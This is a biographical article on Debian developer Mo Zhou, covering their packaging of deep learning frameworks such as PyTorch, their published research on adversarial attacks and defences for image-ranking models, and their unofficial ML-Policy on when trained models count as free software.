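# Mo Zhou (lumin): Debian developer and deep learning robustness researcher

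## Joining Debian and packaging deep learning software

Mo Zhou, whose Debian account name is lumin, is a Debian developer and computer vision researcher. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble and publish, and Zhou has packaged numerical and deep learning software for it for about a decade. Zhou lists Johns Hopkins University as an affiliation on their Debian code-hosting profile, and writes on their Debian homepage, "Software freedom is my origin." They have published research on attacks and defences for image-ranking models. They also wrote an unofficial Debian policy on when a trained model counts as free software. In April 2025 they put the same question to the whole project, but they withdrew the proposal in May before any vote.

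### Debian, free software and trained models

Debian takes programs written by other people (the "upstream" projects) and turns each into a package of source code and build instructions. Debian's machines compile the package into files that users can install with one command. Debian developers are full members of the project who can vote, and most can also upload packages. A new package waits in a queue called NEW until the FTP masters, the team in charge of the archive, have reviewed it. It then enters "unstable", or "experimental" if it is still rough. From unstable it moves to "testing", which becomes the next stable release about every two years.

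Debian considers software free if it meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Its licence must let anyone use it for any purpose, change it and pass it on, and the package must include the source code. Developers usually take "source code" to mean the preferred form of modification, which is the form someone would choose for changing the work. Free software goes into the archive's main section if it builds and runs without anything from outside main. Free software that depends on non-free parts goes into contrib, and software that fails the DFSG goes into non-free. Only main counts as Debian proper. When developers disagree about a rule of this kind, they can settle it by general resolution. A developer proposes a text, five others sponsor it, and after a discussion period the developers vote by ranking the options.

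A deep learning program fits these rules awkwardly, because much of what it does depends on numbers that nobody wrote. Zhou (2019) explained to fellow developers how these numbers are produced in *Deep Learning & Debian Development*. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to turn one array of numbers into another. Training starts from random weights. The training code runs the network on examples from the training data, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. The code then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. It repeats this until the loss levels off. The resulting file of weights is the trained model. Anyone with the file can run the model, but reproducing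 it requires the training code and data.

Most of Zhou's packaging work involves deep learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are used to train and run models. Although their upstream developers publish them under free licences, getting them into Debian has taken years.

### From contributor to developer

Zhou started contributing to Debian in October 2014, according to their signed statement in Debian's *Declaration of intent* (2016). They used the statement, dated 13 August 2016, to apply to become a Debian Maintainer, a status below Debian Developer that allows a contributor to upload particular packages without a sponsor. By then they maintained Caffe, an early deep learning framework in C++, and four packages of Torch, the Lua framework that preceded PyTorch. They also helped to maintain Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, which programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's graphics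 processors (GPUs). Their other packages were unrelated to neural networks and included a progress viewer for command-line tools and a set of Chinese sayings for the program fortune. Zhou wrote that they aimed to keep working on the frameworks and "make debian a better candidate for machine learning / deep learning". Debian granted the status on 29 August.

Zhou applied for full membership on 28 June 2018, explaining in Debian's *Declaration of intent* (2018) that they wanted to upload packages alone. Three developers vouched for them within a day. In Debian's *Advocate* (2018), one recalled working with Zhou on the CUDA toolkit for two years. Another put the number of uploads Zhou had signed as a Maintainer at 142, and had seen Zhou helping others on the list for newcomers. An application manager reported on 29 July, and Zhou became a developer on 4 August 2018, according to Debian's log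 of the application. Debian's membership page for Zhou lists two people whom they later advocated, Shengqi Chen and Cordell Bloor, who both now do a good deal of the work described below.

### Why the frameworks resist packaging

In April 2019, eight months after becoming a developer, Zhou abandoned TensorFlow and related packages, vowing in a message to the other developers, *Bits from /me* (Zhou, 2019), to "never touch them again". Zhou meant the message to warn future maintainers, and it is still a good guide to the difficulties of packaging this software.

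Most of a network's running time goes into multiplying large matrices. Programs do this through a library with a standard interface called BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). Several libraries offer the interface, but their speeds differ greatly. The reference version is dependable but slow, OpenBLAS and BLIS are fast and free, and Intel's MKL is fast but non-free. Because they share an interface, Debian can treat them as interchangeable. According to the Debian Wiki's *Handle different versions of BLAS and LAPACK*, an administrator picks one with a single command, and programs linked to the standard library name then use it without being recompiled. Zhou built the same kind of switch for Gentoo in a 2019 Google Summer of Code project. They had complained in their proposal to Gentoo's developers that the distribution had properly integrated none of the fast libraries. By July they were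 finishing the work and its documentation.

Some matrix code, however, is not in a replaceable library. TensorFlow relies on Eigen, which consists entirely of C++ header files, so the compiler builds Eigen's routines into TensorFlow itself. A Debian package for ordinary PCs has to run on every 64-bit x86 processor, including the oldest, and a program crashes if it uses an instruction that the processor lacks. The compiler therefore may not use the newer vector (SIMD) instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The most important set here is AVX2, on Intel chips since 2013. OpenBLAS avoids the problem by including several versions of its core routines and choosing among them when it runs. TensorFlow had no adequate mechanism of that sort for its Eigen code.

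GPU support is another problem, because CUDA is proprietary and so is cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural network routines, which Zhou thought no serious user would do without. Zhou had a cuDNN package ready but did not upload it because they found the licence "too scary". They wrote to Nvidia for advice on redistributing the library and got no answer. A framework in main therefore has to do without Nvidia acceleration. In *Deep Learning & Debian Development*, Zhou wrote that such a package would serve for teaching, quick trials and small jobs, and that serious users should install from the Python package managers pip or conda.

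TensorFlow's build system, Bazel, posed another problem. Packages in main have to build from what is already in the archive, without downloading anything from the internet. Zhou estimated that Bazel downloaded about 3 gigabytes before it began to build TensorFlow. He wrote a replacement build for the C++ library, but the Python module, which most people use, would have needed far more work.

Some of these problems came from Debian's rules and others from a shortage of labour. Somebody willing to patch an enormous code base could have made Eigen choose its code at run time, but volunteers could not have changed Nvidia's licence.

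### SIMDebian and DUPR

Before giving up, Zhou had tried two ways round the limits. Both left Debian's rules alone and worked outside the official archive.

In February 2019, Zhou announced SIMDebian, a partial fork of Debian covering only the packages that stood to gain from compilation for newer processors. Zhou changed only dpkg, which supplies the default compiler settings, so that it added a flag for a newer processor. Anyone could then rebuild an unmodified Debian package and get faster code. To show the gain, Zhou timed a small Eigen program that multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Intel laptop chip. The program took 3.11 seconds when compiled for Debian's baseline, 1.99 seconds for a 2011 processor generation, and 1.33 seconds for Haswell, the 2013 generation that introduced AVX2. These were rough timings of one program on one machine, but noise is unlikely to explain a 2.3-fold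 speedup. Zhou also reported about 1.0 second for OpenBLAS, but that comparison is looser because the OpenBLAS time covers only the multiplication, while the Eigen times cover the whole run, including filling the matrices with random numbers.

Other developers doubted that a fork was the right approach. Drew Parsons suggested optional packages for particular processors, to install over the standard ones. Zhou replied that this looked elegant in theory but would make packaging much harder, since each package would need protection against crashes on older machines. Guillem Jover pointed to a feature of the system's library loader that picks the best version of a library for the hardware. Zhou conceded in *Bits from /me* that this was the most workable option inside Debian, though it makes packages bulky. When Zhou reviewed the options again in July 2021, Paul Wise (2021) thought the loader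 feature was the only one Debian could implement entirely within its own archive, and asked how bulky the packages really were.

In April 2019, Zhou released a first version of the toolkit for DUPR, the Debian User Repository, which held recipes instead of compiled packages. A user downloaded a recipe and built the package locally, as people do with Gentoo or with Arch Linux's user repository. Users could compile for their own processors, so nobody had to maintain separate binaries for each processor generation. Recipes could also fetch non-free files straight from upstream, so Debian never redistributed them. The drawbacks were that compiling took time and that the recipes had not gone through Debian's review. Zhou was then a trainee on the FTP team, reviewing other people's packages, and admitted that it might look funny for such a person to propose something so indifferent to the standards.

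The idea behind SIMDebian has lasted better than the fork. In a December 2024 exchange about packaging llama.cpp, a program for running language models, Zhou noted that PyTorch had since begun selecting processor-specific code automatically, and Zhou's correspondent mentioned that Ubuntu was exploring a variant for processors with AVX2. The Debian Wiki page *Architecture variants for Debian / Ubuntu* cites SIMDebian as prior art for a plan to let Debian-based systems build packages for newer processors while keeping the old baseline.

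### The Deep Learning Team

Despite their farewell, Zhou went back to TensorFlow and uploaded version 2.0 to the NEW queue. The FTP masters objected to the copy of Eigen inside it. Debian discourages bundled copies of libraries that it already packages, but TensorFlow would not compile against Debian's own Eigen. Zhou angrily removed their name from the list of maintainers. Sean Whitton rejected the upload in March 2020 at Zhou's request, but he considered the question still open because Debian's policy says that packages "should" not bundle such copies, rather than "must" not. A month later, in *Reviving tensorflow packaging effort*, Andreas Tille (2020) asked for volunteers to try again and hoped for "some real team" to share the work.

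The team took shape that month. Zhou was already working in a group called deeplearning-team on Debian's code-hosting site. They gave the Debian Science and Debian Med teams access to it and borrowed the Science team's mail address for its packages. In May they asked for a dedicated public mailing list, arguing that machine learning had outgrown the science list and that the small team packaging ROCm, AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA, needed an address too. The first name, debian-mlhwaccl, was hard to search for, so Zhou changed it to debian-ai. The Deep Learning Team's page expands "AI" as "Artificial Idiot". The list opened in September 2020 as the main channel for both the deep learning and ROCm teams.

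In the team's April 2020 report, *Quick Bits*, Zhou wrote that TensorFlow was waiting on Bazel, which one developer was trying to package, while PyTorch was nearly ready. Zhou had removed all of PyTorch's bundled third-party code, packaged six missing dependencies separately and sent the changes upstream, where PyTorch's developers responded quickly. Debian was then fast-tracking COVID-19 software through the NEW queue. Zhou considered using that route but found that none of the relevant projects seemed to need PyTorch, and left the packages to be processed in the normal order.

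PyTorch 1.6 entered Debian's experimental distribution in September 2020, and version 1.7 entered unstable that November, for CPUs only. Zhou told Christian Kastner that they could not use the CPU-only version in their own research. In December, Zhou proposed in *Plan of deep learning team for next stable release?* (2020) that Debian buy a machine with Nvidia GPUs to build and test packages, and perhaps to train free models. A new field in each package's description would state which hardware the package needed. Zhou wrote that the "core problem" was whether Debian would accept non-free drivers on its own machine. In May 2021, Zhou's status page for the team still had no concrete plan for infrastructure.

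### PyTorch, BLAS and ROCm in 2025 and 2026

PyTorch is now an established Debian package. On 22 September 2026, Debian's *pytorch* tracker page listed version 2.12.1 in testing and unstable and 2.6.0 in stable, for five processor architectures. Upstream had reached 2.14 by then. Debian had scheduled the package for automatic removal from testing on 29 October unless someone fixed a bug in one of its dependencies.

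Zhou no longer maintains Debian's PyTorch package alone. According to Debian's upload history, they made five of the uploads to unstable and experimental in 2025, the last on 18 August, and Shengqi Chen made six. Every later upload through June 2026 came from Chen, Aron Xu or Mario Limonciello. According to the package's changelog, Zhou rewrote the dependency rules in March 2025 so that a program built against PyTorch accepts the ordinary, CUDA or ROCm version. In August they repaired PyTorch's distributed computing module so that vLLM, a program for serving language models, could work with it. The package's BLAS support needs less attention because Debian's switchable libraries are in place. Zhou extended the BLAS tests to the CUDA version in October 2024, and Xu adjusted them in May 2026.

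Zhou was interested in ROCm because it could give Debian a free way to use a GPU. In 2020 they offered to maintain it if it ran without non-free components, and Étienne Mollier (2020) volunteered to help. Zhou, Mollier and Cordell Bloor are among the uploaders of a ROCm tool in the current stable release. In March 2025 Zhou posted a first ROCm package of CuPy, a Python library for numerical work on GPUs. In February 2026 Ubuntu accepted a ROCm version of PyTorch, which Limonciello prepared and signed from an AMD address. Ubuntu credits Zhou and Chen among the original maintainers. Debian's own ROCm version was still being fixed in July, when Zhou merged a series of patches by Talha Can Havadar. One patch excluded a recent family of AMD graphics cards because the compiler crashed on it.

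Zhou also packaged a CUDA version of PyTorch from the same source. Because it needs non-free components, it is in Debian's contrib section rather than main. It first entered the archive in July 2023, and Zhou is its only listed uploader. The package has since fallen behind; as of June 2026, its latest upload was version 2.6.0, from April 2025. Debian removed it from testing in November 2025. Zhou returned to it on 2 August 2026 with a change they described as an attempt to fix the build, adding that "we still miss some dependencies".

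## Research on attacks and defences for image-ranking models

Zhou trained as a computer vision researcher alongside their packaging work. They took bachelor's and master's degrees at Xidian University under Zhenxing Niu, worked as a research assistant at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and then did a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University under Vishal Patel. They also had research placements at Wormpex AI Research, Microsoft and Google Research, and are now an applied scientist at Amazon. Between 2020 and 2022, Zhou was first author of four papers on how someone can manipulate an image search engine by changing a picture almost imperceptibly, and how to make that harder.

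### Triplet loss and adversarial training

A shop that lets customers search by photograph has to rank its product pictures by their similarity to the photograph. The usual method is deep metric learning, in which a neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. The shop then ranks the product pictures by the distance between their embeddings and the photograph's, with the nearest first.

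To train such a network, researchers often use the triplet loss. Each training example consists of an anchor image a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. Writing d for distance and m for a fixed margin, the loss is

max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m).

The loss is zero when the negative is at least m farther from the anchor than the positive is. Suppose m is 0.2, the positive is at distance 0.6 and the negative is at 1.0. Then 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.2 is below zero, so the loss is 0. If a perturbation changes the distances to 0.9 and 0.7, the loss rises to 0.4 and the negative ranks ahead of the positive.

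Attackers find such perturbations using gradients, which developers also use to train models. They compute how changing each pixel would affect their goal, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that advances it, trim the result to stay within a limit ε, and repeat. The limit is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of eight brightness levels out of 255. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, requires access to the model's weights, which makes it a "white-box" attack. The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly.

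### Raising and lowering an item's rank

*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to manipulate a ranking. A seller could perturb a product picture to raise its rank, or a competitor's picture to lower it. Someone who intercepts the photograph a customer searches with could perturb that photograph to promote or demote chosen products.

A rank has no useful gradient because it changes in whole steps. The attack therefore replaces it with a sum of terms modelled on the triplet loss. To raise a candidate c for a query q, the attacker looks for a perturbation r that minimises the sum of max(0, d(q, c + r) − d(q, x)) over every image x in the database. Each term falls to zero once the candidate is nearer to the query than x is. Attacks on the query add a term that holds the most relevant other results in place, because a query that suddenly returned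 unrelated images would look odd.

The paper gives ranks as percentages of the whole list, with 0% at the top. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbing a candidate moved it from 50% to 2.1% on average for one chosen query. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.3, which is conventional for MNIST but would be very visible in a photograph. Product photographs were far more vulnerable. On Stanford Online Products (SOP), which has about 120,000 eBay pictures, a limit of ε = 0.01 was enough to move candidates from 50% to 0.0%, after rounding. The same limit moved candidates near the top down to 99.7%.

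Attackers who did not know the model had less success. MNIST images that Zhou and colleagues perturbed to attack one network rose only to 31.3% in the ranking when tested on a larger one.

As a defence, they first tried ordinary adversarial training, but the training loss diverged. They then trained on images altered to move each embedding as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. All their attacks depend on moving embeddings, so a network that resists large shifts should resist all of them. The defence worked fairly well on MNIST, where the attack that had reached 2.1% now reached only 30.7%. On SOP, the same kind of attack still reached 7.5% at ε = 0.01 and 0.1% at ε = 0.06. The defence also made ordinary searches worse. On SOP, recall at 1 (R@1), the percentage of queries whose top result belongs to the right class, fell from 63.1 to 46.4.

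### Changing the order of results

Customers click more on higher-ranked products, so an attacker could shift sales by reordering only the first few results. This would be harder to notice than moving a product from the bottom of the list to the top. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) perturbed the query so that selected results came back in an order the attacker had specified.

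For each pair of results that should appear in a given order, the white-box version adds a penalty if the distances are the wrong way round. Some orders are impossible. For example, if three embeddings lie on a straight line, no query can be farthest from the middle one. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted how many pairs came out in the requested order. They requested random orders, so an unperturbed query would get about half the pairs right. With the top five results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale clothing pictures, the attack got 64% right at ε = 2/255 and 80% at ε = 16/255. With 25 results, it got only 57% right at ε = 16/255.

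A real online shop does not reveal its model's weights, and it shows only the first page or so of results. For this "black-box" setting, the researchers devised a score that needs only the visible list. Each pair of items scores +1 if it is in the requested order and −1 if it is in the wrong order or either item has dropped off the list. The attacker tries many slightly different perturbations and uses the changes in score to estimate how to adjust the perturbation next.

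They tested this on JD SnapShop, the image search service of a large Chinese online retailer, which returned 50 results per query and allowed each user 500 queries a day. In their showcase example, they kept the first result in place and reversed the next four. This took 200 queries and about 170 seconds, and changed no pixel value by more than 1/255. Wider tests were less successful. Across 200 attempts on the top ten results, with 100 queries each, about 59% of pairs ended up in the requested order. On Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, using ε = 8/255, the figure was about 73% for the top five results and about 50%, no better than chance, for the top 25.

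In experiments, the attack worked on commercial services, but not reliably. It failed when many products had identical similarity scores, and on JD SnapShop larger perturbations tended to push the selected products off the list.

### Why the hardest examples cause collapse

Later in 2021, Zhou returned to the failure of ordinary adversarial training. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attributed it to model collapse, in which a network gives nearly every image the same embedding. This makes the network useless for search because nearly all images are about equally close to one another.

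The triplet loss suggests why this happens. If all distances are zero and the margin is 0.2, every triplet has a loss of 0.2, whatever the attacker does. A network that still separates images can have a loss as high as 2.2 under attack, because these models scale embeddings to length 1, which allows distances of up to 2. If the attacked triplets usually have a loss above 0.2, training can reduce it by giving all images the same embedding.

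The 2020 defence, called Embedding-Shifted Triplet (EST) in the new paper, avoided collapse but trained inefficiently. It moved embeddings in arbitrary directions, which could make a difficult triplet easy, so the network learned nothing from it. It could also put a negative on the wrong side of the anchor's class, and the training step then pushed the negative towards the images it should have moved away from.

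Zhou and colleagues replaced EST with Anti-Collapse Triplet (ACT). ACT leaves the anchor unchanged and perturbs the positive and negative so that their embeddings move towards each other. The triplet loss then trains the network to separate them again. If the attack succeeds completely, the two are equally far from the anchor and the loss equals the margin, 0.2. The attack goes no further, so it does not create the extreme losses that can lead to collapse.

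The paper also introduced the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), because earlier work had no common measure of how well a ranking model withstood attack. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of ten results from nine white-box attacks, including the four from 2020. Some attacks are designed to push the right answer out of first place, and others to move an embedding as far as possible or make two unrelated images look alike. Zhou released the attacks, defences and scoring code as a Python library.

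On MNIST, ACT scored 78.6 to EST's 40.5, with almost no loss of R@1. It also beat EST on the other four datasets, but both defences made ordinary searches on those datasets noticeably worse. The reported gains over EST range from 60% to 540%, with the largest on CUB, a set of bird photographs, where EST scored only 5.3.

### Hardness Manipulation

ACT needed many attack steps per training image to be effective, so it took a lot of computation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (2022), Zhou and Patel proposed controlling the difficulty of the training examples directly. They defined a triplet's hardness as H = d(a,p) − d(a,n). Their method, Hardness Manipulation, perturbs all three images to raise H until it reaches a chosen target. Setting the target to the triplet's original hardness gives ordinary training, while setting it to the maximum of 2 gives full adversarial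 training.

In the earlier example, the distances of 0.6 and 1.0 give a hardness of −0.4. With a target of −0.1, the attack might move them to 0.75 and 0.85. The loss rises from 0 to 0.1, so the network has something to learn, but the positive still ranks first.

Zhou and Patel first took their targets from the hardness of other, unperturbed triplets. They tried ten pairings on CUB in which the target was on average harder than the starting triplet, and training collapsed in eight of them. The useful targets were "semihard", between −0.2 and 0, which means the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. The final method sets the target from the previous training step's loss. The target stays near −0.2 while the loss is high and rises towards 0 as the loss falls, so the network can learn a reasonable embedding before it faces stronger attacks. A further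 loss term keeps the perturbed anchor close to the original.

The table compares the defences on CUB, Cars-196 (photographs of cars) and SOP. Each cell gives R@1 on ordinary images, followed by ERS. All the models are ResNet-18s, and the defended ones were trained against 32-step attacks with ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | No defence | EST (2020) | ACT (2021) | Hardness Manipulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
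| CUB | 53.9 / 3.8 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 34.9 / 36.0 |
| Cars-196 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 60.2 / 46.0 |
| SOP | 62.9 / 4.0 | 46.0 / 31.7 | 47.5 / 50.8 | 46.8 / 61.6 |

The result on Cars-196 is the most impressive, because the model became much more robust and lost only 2.3 points of R@1. The new method also needed less computation, reaching an R@1 of 61.7 and an ERS of 47.9 on that dataset with eight attack steps instead of 32. Zhou and Patel acknowledged that much of the advantage in R@1 came from an existing way of choosing triplets. ACT with the same sampling kept a higher R@1 on CUB, 39.4, but its ERS was only 24.2.

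These defended models were still far from secure. Under the strongest attacks on the top result, the 2022 model ranked the right class first for fewer than one in five CUB queries.

ERS also means little without R@1, as one of the failed runs shows. With a constant target of 0, the network collapsed and put every image in the same place. Its R@1 fell to 0.8, but its ERS was 29.7, almost the same as the 29.6 of a working version of the defence trained with the same number of attack steps. No attack can move the embeddings of a collapsed network, so it got the maximum score on the part of the test that measures this movement.

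### Later tests and alternatives

A model with a high ERS has resisted nine particular attacks, but a better attack might still succeed. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) instead offers a mathematical guarantee. It smooths an existing model to limit how quickly the output can change as the image changes, then uses that limit to calculate a radius within which no perturbation can alter the R@1 result. This radius limits the overall size of the perturbation, while Zhou's ε limits the change to each pixel separately, so the results are not directly comparable.

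Other researchers have questioned whether defences for ranking work in other uses of deep metric learning. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, Ke (2025) studied clustering, where a program groups unlabelled images by distance. An attacker may control both of the images being compared in clustering, but usually controls only one in a search. Ke argued that existing defences could not be reused because their training requires labelled reference images, which clustering does not have.

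That argument concerned two defences by other groups. Ke tested defences adapted from classifiers but not EST, ACT or Hardness Manipulation, and it is unclear whether the argument applies to these three. They need class labels during training, but EST and Hardness Manipulation perturb all three images in a triplet, so the network trains on distances between two perturbed images. ERS, however, perturbs one image at a time, so a good score is weak evidence about clustering. In Ke's experiments on CUB, an attack with ε = 8/255 cut an undefended model's R@1 from 53.3 to 7.2. Adapted adversarial training kept it at 18.0, and Ke's own method, which trains several networks together and combines their votes, kept it at 24.0.

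More recent work often starts from much larger pretrained models. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested image search with adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs. The attack pushes the query's embedding as far as possible from its original position, which is also the principle behind EST. At ε = 4/255, the best robust model still returned images with the right content, while DreamSim, a similarity model without adversarial training, did not.

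*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, published in November 2026, applies ranking defences to a new task, working out where a photograph was taken by matching it to pictures of known places. It cites Zhou's three defences and a successor, CA-TRIDE, which treats anchors and candidates separately and adjusts the attack to how close the model is to collapse. The paper criticises this line of work for relying on small networks and for losing about 15 to 26 points of R@1 on CUB and SOP. Its own method includes a safeguard against collapse because of the failures reported in these earlier papers.

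### Zhou's later research

Several machine learning researchers are called Mo Zhou, and bibliographies mix up their papers. For example, ML Anthology lists the 2022 paper with Patel on the same page as theoretical work with Rong Ge and Jianfeng Lu, none of which appears in Zhou's own list of publications.

Zhou's publication list shows a gradual move away from ranking attacks. In 2024 Zhou published the journal version of the ACT paper, a conference paper with Patel, and a journal paper with Yatong Bai, Patel and Somayeh Sojoudi. In 2025 Zhou published with Kangfu Mei and Patel at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and was first author of a paper with Google researchers at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Zhou now describes their main interests as models that combine images and language, and keeping models accurate on data that differs from their training data.

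## ML-Policy: when a trained model counts as free software

On 12 July 2018, about three weeks before becoming a Debian developer, Zhou asked Debian's main development list whether a trained model could be free software. Someone had proposed packaging Leela Zero, a free program that plays Go using the method of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The developers reached no conclusion, and a year later Zhou drafted the document now called ML-Policy to answer the question.

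### The Leela Zero discussion

In *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications*, Zhou, writing as Lumin (2018), concluded that a model under the GPL, a licence that obliges distributors to supply source code, may not be "totally 'free'" even if nobody has broken the licence. Nearly everyone trains networks with Nvidia's proprietary CUDA and cuDNN, which can make training more than 100 times faster. A job that takes a day on a GPU would take months on an ordinary processor. People usually change a network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further from its existing weights, and reproduce it by training again from random weights. Both are impractical without Nvidia's software.

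Ian Jackson agreed that such models were not free, but for a different reason. He argued that software in main should be buildable from source using only packages in main, and that for a neural network "the source code is the training data". He also argued that because the GPL defines source code as the preferred form for modification, anyone who passes on a GPL model without its training data is probably breaking the licence, so Debian could not put such a model even in contrib.

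In reply to Jackson, Zhou brought up AlexNet, an image classifier. The framework and training code were free and the weights were in the public domain, but the training images came from ImageNet, whose terms looked non-free. Zhou accepted that this kept AlexNet out of main and suggested contrib for models under permissive licences such as MIT or BSD, which do not require anyone to supply source. They added that the "biggest problem lies in the big data".

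The maintainer of the Leela Zero package complained that Zhou had not looked at the package, which contained no weights. The training code was free, and volunteers had produced more than a terabyte of game records and released them into the public domain. Only the computing power was out of reach, since the upstream project estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. Leela Zero therefore passed Jackson's test, because it had published all its source, but failed Zhou's, because nobody could rebuild the weights with the free software and hardware available. Debian later accepted the package.

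### From first draft to team document

Zhou returned to the question in May 2019, when they were considering a package of datasets and models for NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language. They announced a first draft on 21 May in another *Bits from /me* message, calling it "conservative and overkilling". The draft divided models into Free, ToxicCandy and Non-free.

In the draft, Zhou also asked developers to discuss any neural network software for a critical task before packaging it, because attackers can manipulate neural networks. The examples given were face-recognition logins, voice assistants that can run commands, and self-driving cars. Zhou's first ranking paper showed this kind of manipulation a year later.

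In July 2019 Zhou renamed the draft ML-Policy and asked for more test cases in *Preparing: ML-Policy*. They wanted to merge it into the Debian Policy Manual, the rulebook for packages, and asked the manual's editors how to do so in *On the preparation for the ML-Policy merger* (2019). Sean Whitton thought the document would be very useful but said it could not go into the manual. The manual requires software in main to meet the DFSG but does not explain how to interpret them, because that is the FTP masters' job and the editors have no power to do it.

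ML-Policy has therefore stayed unofficial. Zhou had moved it to the Deep Learning Team's part of Debian's code-hosting site by April 2020, when they announced version 0.2 in *Quick Bits*. The new version dropped the rules on critical tasks and added rules for programs that combine several models or mix free and non-free material. A disclaimer at the top still says that the draft does not represent Debian's view. Some readers have taken it for Debian policy anyway, and danpb (2024) had to point out the disclaimer in *Debian policy*, a comment on the news site LWN. When Christian Bayle suggested in March 2025 that the Deep Learning Team mention ML-Policy on its page, the reply on the team's list was that it was "very unofficial" and that a general resolution was coming soon.

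### The classes of model

Gard (2021), in *Clarification regarding "complete training program" in ML policy draft*, quoted the conditions for a Free Model, which can go into main. The model must have a free licence that complies with the DFSG. Its training data must also be under an explicitly free licence, and anyone must be able to get the data anonymously. If the model learned in a simulator, as a game-playing program might, the simulator must be free instead. The training program must be "present and complete".

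A ToxicCandy model has a free licence, but its training data is unknown or non-free. Zhou chose the name to warn developers that the licence makes the model look safe to package, but packaging it may raise hard questions about copyright and freedom. ML-Policy keeps these models out of main by default, though version 0.2 introduced a whitelist of exceptions. In 2018 Zhou had suggested putting them in contrib.

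The boundary between ToxicCandy and Non-free models was unclear at first. The first draft also classed a model as Non-free if its training data was unknown or non-free, and Ben Hutchings asked whether ToxicCandy was supposed to be a subset of Non-free. Later discussions separated the two by licence. A model without a free licence is Non-free, and belongs in the non-free section if Debian may distribute it. In July 2019 Zhou split a fourth class, the Sourceless Model, from ToxicCandy for models that could do no serious harm if they misbehaved, but removed it in version 0.2 because it complicated things.

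Suppose a developer wants to package a program that identifies birds. The upstream project publishes the weights under the MIT licence, along with complete training code, but does not disclose the photographs it used. The licence and the code meet the conditions for a Free Model, but the photographs do not, so the model is ToxicCandy. Users may run, share and fine-tune it, but they cannot check the photographs for mislabelled birds, or correct the labels and retrain it. The model would still be ToxicCandy if the project released the photographs for academic use only, but it would become Free if the project released them under a free licence.

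It was less clear whether a ToxicCandy model breaks the DFSG. In October 2020 Zhou proposed that maintainers who removed such models from upstream source code add "+dfsg" to the version number, the usual sign that something failed the DFSG. Andrius, another contributor, objected that ToxicCandy models comply with the DFSG by definition, since they have free licences. He preferred the neutral "+ds". On that view ML-Policy was stricter than the DFSG. In the General Resolution he proposed to the whole project in 2025, Zhou took the opposite view, that these models fail the DFSG.

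Maintainers who tried to apply ML-Policy found other gaps. Gard had a model with free data, but its training program was more than five years old and depended on frameworks now hard to obtain. Gard got it working, but asked whether a program that no longer ran would still count as "present and complete". Another rule requires a package with a model to include the training program or "suggest" the package that provides it, which tells users they may want to install it. IOhannes (2024), in *ml-policy*, pointed out that this is useless when the model is compiled into a library, because the user cannot replace the model without rebuilding the library. Opus, a popular audio codec, was such a case. Its Debian maintainer reported in *ML-policy in action?* (2024) that it had just added neural networks. The codec's developers had published the training code and links to the datasets, which were all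 free and came to about 80 GB compressed.

### Reproducing a model

For ordinary software, Debian developers try to make builds reproducible, so that compiling the same source twice gives identical files and anyone can check that a package matches its source. Zhou's first draft set the same bit-for-bit standard for models. This is hard to meet even if training always starts from the same random numbers, because GPUs do many additions in parallel, and their order, which affects rounding, can vary between runs. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of training steps, these differences can grow.

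Sam Hartman argued that Debian only needed a test of whether two models were equivalent for its purposes, and Zhou lowered the standard to "Numerically Reproducible" in May 2019. To check a model, someone trains it twice without changing anything and sees whether the results and training curves match. Another contributor wanted to class any model that failed this test as ToxicCandy, because nobody could confirm that it came from the stated data.

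ML-Policy does not require Debian to do this checking. In June 2019 Zhou decided that Debian need not retrain Free Models on its own machines, since retraining would use a lot of energy and developers' time and produce almost nothing new. Debian would not have to store the datasets either, because they would overwhelm its archive. These are large concessions, since Jackson had wanted Debian to build models from source like everything else in main. Under ML-Policy, Debian can distribute weights it has never rebuilt, as long as the data and code exist for someone else to rebuild them.

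### Mozc and other models already in main

Zhou made those concessions in response to Osamu Aoki's *Concern for: A humble draft policy on "deep learning v.s. freedom"* (2019). Aoki warned that the draft would expel Mozc, one of the most popular Japanese input methods, from main. Mozc converts phonetic typing into ordinary Japanese text, using statistical parameters that Google trained on unpublished data. Google released the parameters under a BSD licence, so Mozc fits the definition of ToxicCandy exactly, although its methods are older than deep learning. A Japanese dictionary in main had similarly been trained on texts sold on expensive DVDs under restrictive terms.

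Aoki thought Debian should accept such data if people could modify it and retrain it with free tools. "We never asked how they are originally made," Aoki wrote. Aoki added that Debian accepts photographs without asking what camera software produced them, and that its own logo was made in Photoshop. Dictionaries also draw on earlier works that may not be free.

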